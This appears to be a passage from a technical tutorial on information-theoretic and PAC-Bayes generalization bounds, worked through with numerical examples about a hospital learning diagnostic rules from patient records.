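In the coin example, the training set is one fair flip Z, and the output W matches it with probability 0.9. Let W serve as a prediction of a flip, with loss 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The training loss is then 0.1 on average. The population loss is 0.5, because W says nothing about a new flip. The gap is 0.4, and with n = 1 and I(W;Z) = 0.368 nats the bound is

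√(0.368/2) = 0.429.

All of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For either value of W, the gap is +0.5 after a match and −0.5 after a mismatch, and the information density is 0.588 or −1.609, respectively. The density therefore equals λ times the gap plus a constant, with λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds with equality at this λ. Under the product distribution, the average of exp(λ × gap) is exactly 5/3, whose logarithm is 0.511. Replacing Hoeffding's λ²/8 with this logarithm gives (0.368 + 0.511)/2.197 = 0.400, the true gap.

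### Sub-Gaussian losses

The proof used the bounded range of the loss only to control an exponential average, so any loss with a similar exponential average will do. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every real λ,

E[ exp( λ(X − E[X]) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²σ²/2 ).

The right-hand side is the exact value for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. In effect, X's tails are no heavier than that Gaussian's. The average of n independent σ-sub-Gaussian variables is (σ/√n)-sub-Gaussian, the same 1/√n scaling as a standard error.

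If ℓ(w, Z) is σ-sub-Gaussian for every w, the same four steps give

| E[gen(W, S)] | ≤ √( 2σ² I(W;S) / n ).

A loss with values in [a, b] is (b − a)/2-sub-Gaussian. For [0, 1] this gives σ = 1/2, which recovers the earlier bound. If the hospital scored its predictions from 0 to 10 instead, σ would be 5 and the bound would be ten times as large, consistent with the change of units. Sub-gamma losses, which have somewhat heavier tails, have a second parameter c. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* derives an upper bound for them with an extra term, c I(W;S)/n.

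### How much information keeps the gap small

For losses in [0, 1], the bound guarantees an average gap of at most 0.05 if the mutual information is at most 2n × 0.05² = 0.005n nats. With 1,000 patients, that is 5 nats, or about 7 bits, for the whole training set. The table gives the bound for several algorithms trained on 1,000 patients.

| Algorithm | Mutual information (nats) | Bound on average gap |
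|---|---|---|
| Ignores its data | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic choice among 1,000 rules, with the same result for 99% of training sets | at most 0.125 | 0.008 |
| Random choice among the 100 best of 1,000 rules | at most 2.3 | 0.034 |
| Any choice among 1,000 rules | at most 6.9 | 0.059 |
| Three parameters, rounded | at most 14.1 | 0.084 |
| Copies each patient's coin-flip label with 90% accuracy | 368 | 0.429 |

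When the algorithm chooses at random among the m best of M rules, its output has entropy ln m given the data, so the mutual information is at most ln M − ln m. Scarlett derives the same limit, but his slides describe the saving as a factor of 1/√m, which greatly overstates it. Here m = 100 reduces the bound from 0.059 to 0.034. A larger m gives a smaller gap but usually a higher training loss, because the algorithm more often picks a worse rule.

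The row with three parameters uses a limit on the number of possible outputs from Xu and Raginsky. If the output is a vector of d real parameters with length at most B, rounding it to a grid fine enough to move it by at most 1/√n leaves at most (2B√(dn))^d possible outputs. This gives a finite bound for the rounded algorithm, even if the original is deterministic and has continuous outputs. The table assumes B = 1.

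The last row describes a lookup table that learns nothing. Suppose the 1,000 patients are fixed, their labels are independent fair coin flips, and the population loss is the expected error on fresh labels for the same patients. Each copied label carries 0.368 nats, so the total is 0.368n and the bound stays at 0.429 for every n, while the true gap stays at 0.4. For the bound to approach zero, the information has to grow more slowly than n. Russo and Zou (2015) show in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, a longer version of their paper, that it does for classes with finite VC dimension d. In the same setting with fixed patients, the information between the true and predicted labels is at most d ln(en/d) when n is at least d. Straight-line rules on two markers have d = 3, which gives at most 20.4 nats for 1,000 patients and a bound of 0.10.

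Zero information means a zero average gap, but individual training sets will still have gaps in both directions. Xu and Raginsky therefore also bound the average size of the gap:

E| gen(W, S) | ≤ √( 2σ² (I(W;S) + ln 2) / n ).

The extra ln 2 arises because the absolute gap is the gap multiplied by its sign. The sign takes only two values, so adding it to the output increases the mutual information with the data by at most ln 2 nats. For losses in [0, 1], zero mutual information and 1,000 patients, the bound is 0.019. This bound still applies to an average over training sets, and a high-probability guarantee for a particular training set requires further work.

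### A partial analogy with communication channels

The capacity of a noisy channel is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can achieve. Xu and Raginsky treat a learning algorithm as such a channel, and the corresponding quantity is the maximum of I(W;S) over all data distributions P_Z, with the examples still independent. Replacing I(W;S) in the bound with this maximum gives a limit on the average gap that holds for every population of patients.

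Hellström and colleagues warn against taking the analogy much further. A communications engineer chooses the input distribution for a fixed channel to get as much information through as possible, whereas the hospital chooses the algorithm for a fixed population of patients to get a low population loss. Minimizing the information would not achieve that, since an algorithm that ignores its data has an average gap of zero but learns nothing.

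Mutual information has a much firmer role in communication than in the generalization bound. Shannon's coding theorem shows that it is the exact limit on the rate of reliable transmission, which codes can approach but not exceed. Mutual information appears in the generalization bound because the proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, in which relative entropy measures the change of distribution. Other inequalities lead to bounds with other measures of dependence.

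### Reporting the most striking result

Russo and Zou considered scientists who explore their data before deciding what to test. In one of their examples, an analyst has data on the activity of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and on each person's weight at three times. He plots the data, decides to look only at the last two times, discards half of the genes because their activity is always low, and reports the gene most strongly correlated with weight change. Standard corrections for multiple testing do not cover this, because they assume that the analyst fixed the tests and the procedure in advance.

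In their model, φ_1, ..., φ_m are all the estimates that the analyst might report, with true values μ_1, ..., μ_m, and T is the index of the one he does report. Each φ_i − μ_i is σ-sub-Gaussian, where σ now plays the role of the standard error of a whole estimate. The average error of the reported value then satisfies

| E[φ_T − μ_T] | ≤ σ √( 2 I(T;φ) ),

where φ stands for the full list of estimates. Learning is a special case. The estimates are the training losses of m hypotheses, T is the hypothesis that the algorithm selects, and σ/√n replaces σ because each training loss is an average over n examples.

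Suppose that an analyst measures 1,000 independent effects, all of them truly zero, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, and reports the largest. By symmetry, each effect is equally likely to come out on top, so I(T;φ) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats. The bias is therefore at most

σ √(2 ln 1,000) ≈ 3.7σ.

The largest of 1,000 such estimates averages about 3.24σ, so the bound is about 15% too high. The ratio of the bound to the true bias approaches 1 as the number of effects grows. The estimate for an effect chosen in advance would reach 3.24σ by chance about 6 times in 10,000, so the largest estimate looks like strong evidence to anyone who does not know about the other 999.

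Real effects reduce the bias. Russo and Zou simulated the same contest with one true effect among the 1,000, increasing its size from 1 to 4 standard errors. As the effect grew, it was chosen more often, so the entropy of the choice fell. Both the bound and the actual bias fell too, while a union bound over 1,000 effects would not have changed.

Some kinds of exploration cause no bias. For example, an analyst might measure many biomarkers and report the average of the one that varies most between patients. This choice can depend heavily on the data, but for independent Gaussian readings the sample variance is independent of the sample average, so I(T;φ) = 0 and the reported average is unbiased. The bias is limited by the information that the choice carries about errors in the estimates, which can be far less than the information it carries about the data as a whole.

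Even a bound based on I(T;φ) can greatly overstate the bias. Suppose there are 1,001 independent estimates, and the value of the first determines which of the other 1,000 is reported, with equal probability for each. Then I(T;φ) is ln 1,000 nats, and the bound is again 3.7σ. The bias is zero, however, because the reported estimate's value did not affect which estimate was selected. The bound counts information about the whole list, but only information about the reported estimate can cause bias. Later bounds that measure the information in each example separately address a related weakness.

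Xu and Raginsky made three changes to Russo and Zou's result to turn it into a theory of learning. They allowed infinitely many hypotheses, which models with continuous parameters require. They also stated the bound in terms of I(W;S), which is often easier to calculate than the information about the list of training losses. And they improved the bound on the average size of the gap, which had a constant of 36 in front of the information term in Russo and Zou's version.

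### Asking the same data many questions

The problem becomes worse when an analyst uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that statistical theory assumes hypotheses are chosen before the data are collected, while researchers share data and reuse them to generate new hypotheses. Feldman and Steinke (2017) quantify the effect in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*. For k questions fixed in advance, each about the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, the largest error is of order √(ln k / n), but it can be of order √(k/n) if the questions depend on earlier answers.

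For example, suppose an analyst has 10,000 patients whose labels are fair coin flips and 1,000 rules that guess at random. The analyst asks for the training accuracy of each rule, reverses the rules that score below 50%, and combines all of them by majority vote. Each rule then beats 50% on the training set by only about 0.4 percentage points, but the vote is about 60% accurate there and 50% accurate on new patients.

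Adding random noise to the answers limits how much information they give about the data. By the chain rule, the total information the analyst has gathered is the sum of what each answer added, given the earlier ones. Russo and Zou therefore suggest an information budget, set in advance from the size of the data set and the bias the analyst will tolerate. Each noisy answer uses up part of the budget, and when it is gone, the analyst has to stop or lose the guarantee. This works without knowing how the analyst chooses the questions, because processing the answers cannot create new information about the data.

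Feldman and Steinke scale the noise to the spread of each quantity in the data. With their recommended settings, k answers reveal at most √(2k ln(2k)) nats in total, which is 123 nats for 1,000 questions. For 10,000 patients, the mutual-information bound therefore limits the average gap of any rule built from the answers to √(123/20,000) ≈ 0.08. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.014, which is small enough for estimating a rule's accuracy. But it is nearly three times the sampling error of 0.005 that the majority vote exploits, and it reduces the vote's training accuracy from about 60% to about 53%.

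Earlier methods limited the same dependence in other ways. Differential privacy requires that replacing any one record changes the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs only slightly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) obtains similar guarantees for algorithms whose outputs have short descriptions, and introduces a quantity called approximate max-information that covers both cases. Short descriptions also limit mutual information, since an output of b bits can take at most 2^b values and so carries at most b ln 2 nats. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible data set, including ones the hospital would never see. Mutual information depends on the actual population, so it can be much smaller than the privacy guarantee implies when the data clearly favor one answer.

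## PAC-Bayes bounds and the relative entropy to a fixed prior

No hospital can evaluate the mutual-information bound, because I(W;S) depends on the unknown distribution of patients. PAC-Bayes bounds replace I(W;S) with D(ρ‖π), the relative entropy of a posterior ρ with respect to a prior π that the hospital fixes before looking at its records. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the records, they limit the average population loss under every posterior at once, in terms of D(ρ‖π) and the average training loss, both of which the hospital can compute. The two averages are

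L(ρ) = E_{w∼ρ}[L(w)]  and  L_S(ρ) = E_{w∼ρ}[L_S(w)].

Hellström and colleagues describe PAC-Bayes theory as a shift from whether particular hypotheses perform well, the question in classical theory, to whether distributions over hypotheses do. Since the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, the hospital can train its model with ten different settings and keep the posterior with the smallest bound, without correcting for having looked at ten.

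McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that the guarantee assumes no relation between the prior and the distribution of the data. For example, a hospital can use medical knowledge to put most of its prior weight on plausible rules. The bound can be small if that knowledge is good, and is large but still valid if it is wrong.

### Origins

Guedj (2019) credits McAllester with the first PAC-Bayes inequalities, which built on remarks in Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). According to Shawe-Taylor's *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the 1997 bound used the volume of a sphere that fits inside the set of hypotheses with no training errors. If the sphere is large, many hypotheses fit the data, so finding one required little adaptation to the data.

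McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, covered a single hypothesis from a countable list and a random choice from a subset of hypotheses, with probabilities proportional to the prior. In the abstract of the 1999 journal version, he says the motive was to combine an informative prior with guarantees that hold for any distribution of independent examples. His *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended the result to arbitrary posteriors and introduced relative entropy into the bound. Around 2002, Matthias Seeger and John Langford replaced the plain difference between the two losses with a binary relative entropy. Olivier Catoni developed bounds with a free parameter λ in a 2003 preprint and in the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). His 2003 bound has the simplest proof.

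### Catoni's bound

Fix λ > 0 in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

L(ρ) ≤ L_S(ρ) + λ/(8n) + ( D(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

The proof, which follows Alquier, starts from Hoeffding's exponential bound for one hypothesis w that does not depend on the records. Its right-hand side, exp(λ²/(8n)), is the same for every w, so averaging both sides over w ∼ π gives

E_{w∼π} E_S[ exp(λ gen(w, S)) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ).

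Next, swap the two averages. The exponential is never negative, so the order of averaging makes no difference, and

E_S[ X(S) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ),  where X(S) = E_{w∼π}[ exp(λ gen(w, S)) ].

The swap is valid only because π is the same for every training set. Suppose the hospital instead put all the prior weight on whichever rule its algorithm had just chosen. With ρ = π, the relative entropy would be zero, and the bound would be the same as for a rule fixed before S was drawn. In the example with ten patients and 1,000 coin-tossing rules, the chosen rule usually makes no errors on S. For δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the false bound on its population loss would then be 0.39, although the true loss is 0.5. The hospital may base π on last year's patients, but not on the ones in S.

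Now take any training set and apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to distributions over hypotheses, with π as the reference and λ gen(w, S) as the function. For every ρ,

λ( L(ρ) − L_S(ρ) ) ≤ D(ρ‖π) + ln X(S).

This step makes the bound hold for all posteriors at once, because X(S) does not depend on ρ. The bound can fail only when X(S) is large, so the proof needs to control the probability of just that one event, whereas the union bound adds up a separate failure probability for each hypothesis.

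X(S) is non-negative and its mean is at most exp(λ²/(8n)), so by Markov's inequality it exceeds exp(λ²/(8n))/δ with probability at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, ln X(S) is at most λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ). Substituting this and dividing by λ gives Catoni's bound.

### Choosing λ

For a given ρ, the bound is smallest at λ = √(8n(D(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))), where it equals L_S(ρ) + √((D(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). But D(ρ‖π), unlike I(W;S), varies with the records, and the theorem requires the hospital to fix λ before seeing them.

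A bad guess of the relative entropy can make the bound much looser. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, a hospital that expects a relative entropy of 50 nats would set λ = 2,060. If the guess is right, the bound adds 0.051 to the training loss. If the relative entropy turns out to be 500 nats, the bound adds 0.27, while the best λ for 500 nats would have given 0.16.

The usual remedy is to prepare a short list of K values and apply the union bound over them, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). Alquier reports that Langford and Caruana used powers of e. Ten of these lie between 1 and 10,000, so the logarithmic term grows by only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. In the 50-nat case, the best value on the list is e⁸ ≈ 2,981, and the bound adds 0.056 instead of 0.051.

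### Comparing the losses by binary relative entropy

The Seeger–Maurer bound has no λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

kl( L_S(ρ) ‖ L(ρ) ) ≤ ( D(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof has the same structure as Catoni's, but n kl(L_S(w)‖L(w)) replaces λ gen(w, S) in the exponential. Everything then depends on the average of exp(n kl(L_S(w)‖L(w))) for a fixed w. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which he first posted in 2004, shows that losses of exactly 0 or 1 make this average largest. For such losses the number of errors is binomial, and the unknown error rate cancels out of the calculation, leaving

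Σ_k C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^{n−k},

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of n. For n ≥ 8 this sum lies between √n and 2√n. Averaging over π, the change of measure and Markov's inequality then give the right-hand side of the bound. Since kl is convex in its two arguments together, Jensen's inequality allows the average over ρ to move inside it.

The earlier version had ln(2n/δ) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. Maurer calls his improvement unspectacular in the size of the bound but significant in the confidence level. For n = 10,000, a bound that had a failure probability of 1 in 100 now has one below 1 in 10,000. He could not explain why the bound has to contain the logarithm of n. Other bounds shrink or remove it but multiply D(ρ‖π) by a constant above 1, which makes them worse when D(ρ‖π) grows faster than ln n, as it usually does in machine learning.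 His lower limit of √n shows that this method of proof cannot remove the term.

Pinsker's inequality for two coins, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the bound into an explicit one:

L(ρ) ≤ L_S(ρ) + √( ( D(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

This is the modern form of McAllester's bound. His 2003 theorem had ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 where the modern form has ln(2√n/δ), and 2n − 1 where it has 2n. Both inequalities are still in use. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) presents the kl bound as the field's foundational theorem and derives the square-root form from it in the same way.

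For 10,000 patients, a relative entropy of 50 nats, δ = 0.05 and a training loss of 0.02, ln(2√n/δ) is 8.3. The square-root bound is

0.02 + √(58.3/20,000) = 0.074.

The kl bound requires kl(0.02‖p) ≤ 0.00583. This inequality has no closed-form solution, but a computer finds in a few steps that the largest p satisfying it is 0.039. The kl bound therefore allows fewer than two extra errors per hundred patients, while the square-root bound allows more than five.

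The kl bound is tighter than the bound from Pinsker's inequality because it accounts for the variance of the loss. When p is close to q, kl(q‖p) is roughly (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a 0-or-1 loss. Pinsker's inequality replaces this variance with its largest possible value, 1/4, but at an error rate of 3% the variance is only 0.029. With no training errors, the kl bound becomes L(ρ) ≤ 1 − e^{−B}, where B is the upper bound on the kl term. For a fixed relative entropy, and apart from the logarithmic term, this shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the Pinsker bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

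Several authors looked for explicit formulas that keep most of this advantage. Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013) obtained

L(ρ) ≤ L_S(ρ) + √( 2 L_S(ρ) B ) + 2B,

and a bound from Thiemann and colleagues holds for every λ between 0 and 2 simultaneously:

L(ρ) ≤ L_S(ρ)/(1 − λ/2) + B/( λ(1 − λ/2) ).

Catoni's 2007 bound takes a different route. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the exact exponential average of a 0-or-1 loss. If such a loss has mean p, the average of e^{−aℓ} is 1 − p(1 − e^{−a}). With a = λ/n fixed in advance, the result is

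L(ρ) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −a L_S(ρ) − (D(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − e^{−a} ).

The table evaluates all six bounds for n = 10,000, D(ρ‖π) = 50 nats and δ = 0.05.

| Upper bound on L(ρ) | Training loss 0 | Training loss 0.02 | Training loss 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni 2003, λ = 2,060 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.351 |
| Square-root | 0.054 | 0.074 | 0.354 |
| Seeger–Maurer (kl) | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.351 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.371 |
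| Thiemann and colleagues, best λ | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.365 |
| Catoni 2007, λ = 6,600 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.381 |

At a training loss of 0.3 the variance is close to 1/4, so the kl bound has almost no advantage over the square-root bound. Catoni's 2007 bound is the smallest at 0.02 and the largest at 0.3 because λ = 6,600 is the best choice for a training loss of 0.02.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that the two best bounds, Catoni's 2007 bound and the kl bound, are closely related. If ln(2√n/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), Catoni's bound holds for all λ simultaneously, and minimizing it over λ gives exactly the kl bound. The extra ln(2√n), here 5.3 nats, allows λ to be chosen after seeing the data. Pascal Germain and colleagues had already derived both bounds from one theorem, which holds for any convex function of the training loss and the population loss. Alquier reports that later work on that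 theorem suggests no other function would give a smaller bound on average than kl, if the ln(2√n) term is ignored.

### The Gibbs posterior

With λ and π fixed, the only parts of Catoni's 2003 bound that depend on the posterior are L_S(ρ) + D(ρ‖π)/λ. The distribution that minimizes this sum is the Gibbs posterior ρ_λ, which reweights the prior by the exponential of minus λ times the training loss:

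dρ_λ/dπ (w) = exp( −λ L_S(w) ) / E_{v∼π}[ exp( −λ L_S(v) ) ].

Minimizing the sum is the same as maximizing −λ L_S(ρ) − D(ρ‖π). The maximizer is ρ_λ, by the Donsker–Varadhan formula applied to the function −λ L_S(w).

At λ = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training loss. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and a uniform prior over 1,000 rules, and that 100 of the rules err on 10% of the records and the other 900 on 30%. With λ = 206, each extra error multiplies a rule's weight by e^{−0.206} ≈ 0.81. The 900 worse rules each make 200 extra errors, so they have practically no weight, and the posterior is nearly uniform over the best 100. The relative entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.151. If the hospital instead picked one of the 100 best rules, the relative entropy would be ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats,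 and the bound would be 0.170 even with the best λ. McAllester concludes more generally that a random choice among many models with similar training losses can have a better guarantee than any one of them.

Alquier warns that changing λ in a Gibbs posterior changes the predictor as well as the bound, whereas for a rule chosen in some other way, λ affects only the bound. If the bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it may give a predictor that performs poorly in practice.

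The Gibbs posterior also comes with a guarantee relative to the best available hypothesis. On average over training sets, Catoni's bound holds without the ln(1/δ) term. Since ρ_λ minimizes the right-hand side for each training set, its average is at most what any fixed distribution ρ would give, and for a fixed ρ the average training loss equals the population loss. Hence

E_S[ L(ρ_λ) ] ≤ inf_ρ { L(ρ) + λ/(8n) + D(ρ‖π)/λ }.

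For a uniform prior over M rules and λ = √(8n ln M), the Gibbs posterior is on average at most √(ln M/(2n)) worse than the best rule on the list. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 patients, this limit is 5.9 percentage points. The hospital cannot compute the right-hand side of the inequality because it does not know the population losses. But unlike a numerical certificate, the inequality limits how much a different method could gain using the same rules.

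For finite classes, McAllester proves that some Gibbs posterior also minimizes his square-root bound, although finding the right λ can involve several local minima. He then shows that a much simpler posterior does nearly as well under mild conditions. It keeps the prior's proportions among hypotheses whose training loss lies in a narrow band and gives zero weight to the rest. For large models, Alquier suggests sampling from the Gibbs posterior by Monte Carlo methods, or restricting ρ to a convenient family, such as Gaussians, and minimizing the bound within it. Because the bound holds for every ρ, the guarantee is valid even if the minimization is imperfect.

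### What the relative entropy charges for

Maurer reads D(ρ‖π) as the information gained in specializing from the prior to the posterior. This is easiest to see when ρ is the prior restricted to a set B of hypotheses and rescaled. The density ratio is then 1/π(B) everywhere on B, so

D(ρ‖π) = ln( 1/π(B) ).

Every halving of the set's prior probability costs ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit.

*PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2025) applies this to a classifier with one threshold. Suppose a blood marker ranges from −1 to 1 and an unknown threshold separates healthy from sick patients perfectly. The prior is uniform over all thresholds, and the posterior is uniform over those consistent with the records, which lie between the highest healthy reading and the lowest sick one. If this interval has width 0.002 after 1,000 patients, the relative entropy is ln(2/0.002) ≈ 6.9 nats. For δ = 0.05, the square-root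 bound is 0.084 and the kl bound is 0.014, compared with 0.32 for the VC bound in the same slides. The union bound gives no guarantee here because there are infinitely many thresholds.

For models with many real-valued parameters, the usual choice is a Gaussian for both distributions. If the prior is N(m₀, σ²I) and the posterior is N(m, s²I) in d dimensions, the formula for a single Gaussian weight adds up over the parameters:

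D(ρ‖π) = ‖m − m₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)( s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²) ).

The first term grows as the posterior's centre moves away from the prior's, and the second grows as the posterior's standard deviation s falls below σ. Take 1,000 parameters with σ = 1. Moving each by 0.1 adds only 5 nats in total. Reducing each standard deviation from 1 to 0.9 adds 10 nats, from 1 to 0.5 adds 318, and from 1 to 0.1 adds 1,807. Once s is small, each further halving adds about 0.69 nats per parameter.

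When the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, Alquier sets s = σ/√n, so the posterior narrows as the data accumulate, and the noise in the parameters raises the training loss by an amount of order √(d/n). Each parameter adds a little less than ½ ln n nats to the relative entropy. For 100 parameters and 10,000 patients, the precision term is about 411 nats. If the centre has moved by 10σ, which adds another 50 nats, the square-root bound is the training loss plus 0.15. Much larger models need a wider posterior or a prior centred closer to the solution. A wide posterior keeps the training loss low only if small changes to the parameters hardly affect the predictions. Researchers call a solution with this property a flat minimum.

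### A posterior on one hypothesis

The hospital may also put all the posterior weight on one hypothesis w. If the prior gives w positive probability, the sum that defines the relative entropy has a single term, 1 · ln(1/π(w)), so

D(ρ‖π) = ln( 1/π(w) ).

This is the set formula with B = {w}. For a uniform prior over M hypotheses, it equals ln M. Catoni's bound with λ = √(8n ln(M/δ)) then gives the union bound from the finite-list case, with the same constants.

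For an unequal prior, the best λ differs between hypotheses. McAllester's proof for countable lists avoids the problem by using the union bound with unequal shares. It allows hypothesis w a failure probability of δπ(w) and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis separately. The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every w on the list satisfies

L(w) ≤ L_S(w) + √( ( ln(1/π(w)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

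This is often called the Occam bound. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, it adds 0.043 for a rule with a prior probability of 1/2 and 0.070 for a rule with a prior probability of 1/1,000. The list of rules can be infinite, as long as the prior probabilities sum to 1. A general PAC-Bayes theorem gives a slightly weaker result for a single rule. The version in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) has ln(2n/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which raises 0.070 to 0.094.

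With a continuous prior, a posterior on a single hypothesis has infinite relative entropy to the prior, so the hospital must round its parameters to a countable grid or use a spread-out posterior.

### Randomized predictors, votes and single draws

L(ρ) is the error rate of a randomized predictor that draws a new hypothesis from ρ for every patient. Few hospitals would want such a predictor, since the same patient could receive different diagnoses on different days. Two common alternatives are taking a weighted vote of the hypotheses and drawing one hypothesis from ρ and using it for all patients.

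A majority vote predicts "sick" if hypotheses with more than half of the posterior weight do. When the vote is wrong about a patient, at least half of the weight is wrong, so twice the wrong weight is at least 1. Averaging over patients gives

error rate of the vote ≤ 2 L(ρ).

In the example with 10,000 patients, the bound of 0.039 on the randomized predictor becomes 0.078 for the vote. Doubling the bound can be far too pessimistic. If three equally weighted rules each err on a separate 10% of patients, the randomized predictor errs 10% of the time and the vote never errs. But the factor of 2 cannot be dropped in general. If rules with 51% of the weight all err on the same 19% of patients and the other rules never err, the randomized predictor's error rate is 9.7% and the vote's is 19%. McAllester expected averaging to do better than random selection, but in 2003 he listed proving a better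 guarantee for averaging as an open problem.

Progress came from measuring how often hypotheses err together. Alquier's slides cite Masegosa and colleagues (2020), who use the joint error, which is the probability that two independent draws from ρ are both wrong about the same patient. The vote is wrong about a patient only if at least half of the weight is wrong, and then both draws are wrong with probability at least 1/4. The vote's error rate is therefore at most four times the joint error. For the three rules above, that gives 0.13 instead of 0.20. The hospital can bound the joint error by treating each pair of hypotheses as one hypothesis, which makes the relative entropy 2D(ρ‖π).

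When the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss. Every upper bound on L(ρ) therefore also applies to the averaged predictor. If the hospital predicts probabilities of disease and scores them by squared error, it can average the predictions without adding a factor of 2 to the bound.

For one hypothesis w drawn once from ρ and then kept, there is a single-draw version of Catoni's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the records and the draw,

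L(w) ≤ L_S(w) + λ/(8n) + ( ln( dρ/dπ (w) ) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

The logarithm of the density ratio at w replaces its average, D(ρ‖π). The proof keeps the exponential average over π, rewrites it as an average over ρ by dividing by the density ratio, and applies Markov's inequality to S and w jointly. For the Gaussian with 1,000 parameters, s = 0.1 and a shift of 0.1 in each parameter, D(ρ‖π) is 1,812 nats and the logarithm has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so a typical draw has nearly the same bound as the randomized predictor. As with any single-draw guarantee, the hospital must fix its rule for choosing ρ beforehand. The bound applies to the noisy parameters the hospital drew, not to the centre m of the Gaussian, for which Hellström and colleagues discuss separate bounds.

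## How the best choice of prior turns relative entropy into mutual information

A PAC-Bayes bound on an algorithm P_{W|S} contains D(P_{W|S}‖π), the relative entropy of its output distribution with respect to a fixed prior π. The mutual-information bound contains I(W;S), which is the average of D(P_{W|S}‖P_W) over training sets. Apart from the averaging, the two quantities differ only in their reference distribution, and an exact identity gives the increase in average relative entropy from using π instead of P_W.

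### The decomposition

For any prior π for which D(P_W‖π) is finite,

E_S[ D(P_{W|S}‖π) ] = I(W;S) + D(P_W‖π).

To prove it, multiply and divide by P_W inside the logarithm:

ln( P_{W|S}(W|S) / π(W) ) = ln( P_{W|S}(W|S) / P_W(W) ) + ln( P_W(W) / π(W) ).

Averaging both sides over the joint distribution of W and S turns the left-hand side into the average relative entropy to π and the first term on the right into I(W;S). The last term involves only W, whose marginal distribution is P_W, so it becomes D(P_W‖π). Information theorists call the resulting identity the golden formula.

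The prior π appears only in D(P_W‖π), which is never negative and is zero only when π = P_W. The algorithm's output distribution P_W is therefore the prior that minimizes the average relative entropy, and the minimum is exactly the mutual information. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* calls P_W the oracle prior.

In the coin example, the output matches a fair flip Z with probability 0.9, and P_W is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the prior is instead π = (0.7, 0.3). If Z = 0, the output distribution is (0.9, 0.1), and its relative entropy to π is 0.116 nats. If Z = 1, the output distribution is (0.1, 0.9), and the relative entropy is 0.794 nats. The average is 0.455 nats, which equals the mutual information, 0.368, plus D(P_W‖π), 0.087. With P_W as the prior, the relative entropy is 0.368 nats for either flip, so π gives a much smaller value when Z = 0. P_W minimises the average relative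 entropy, but another prior can give a smaller value on a particular training set.

For any prior, the average relative entropy is at least I(W;S), so a convenient prior gives an upper limit on the mutual information. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) uses this to analyze a simple search problem. Suppose that each patient carries one of a million gene variants and that exactly one variant causes a disease. An algorithm picks at random among the variants that the records have not ruled out. Take a prior that puts probability 1/2 on the true cause and spreads the rest evenly over the other variants. If the records include a sick patient, the algorithm finds the cause, and the relative entropy is one bit. If they don't, the output is uniform over the remaining variants, and the relative entropy is at most two bits as long as there are no more than 500,000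 records. The mutual information is therefore at most two bits, or 1.39 nats, while the general limit for a million hypotheses is 13.8 nats. Someone running the algorithm couldn't use this prior, because they don't know the cause, but a proof can use it because the cause is the same whichever patients end up in the sample.

### Recovering the mutual-information bound

The proof of Catoni's bound controls ln X(S), where X(S) is the average of exp(λ gen(w, S)) under the prior. The high-probability version uses Markov's inequality. For a bound on the average gap, Jensen's inequality is enough, since E[ln X(S)] ≤ ln E[X(S)] ≤ λ²/(8n). This gives

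E[gen(W, S)] ≤ λ/(8n) + E_S[ D(P_{W|S}‖π) ] / λ = λ/(8n) + ( I(W;S) + D(P_W‖π) ) / λ.

Setting π = P_W makes the last term in the numerator zero, and choosing λ = √(8n I(W;S)) then gives Xu and Raginsky's bound, √(I(W;S)/(2n)). In the coin example, the same steps bound the gap by 0.429 with the prior P_W and by 0.477 with the prior (0.7, 0.3).

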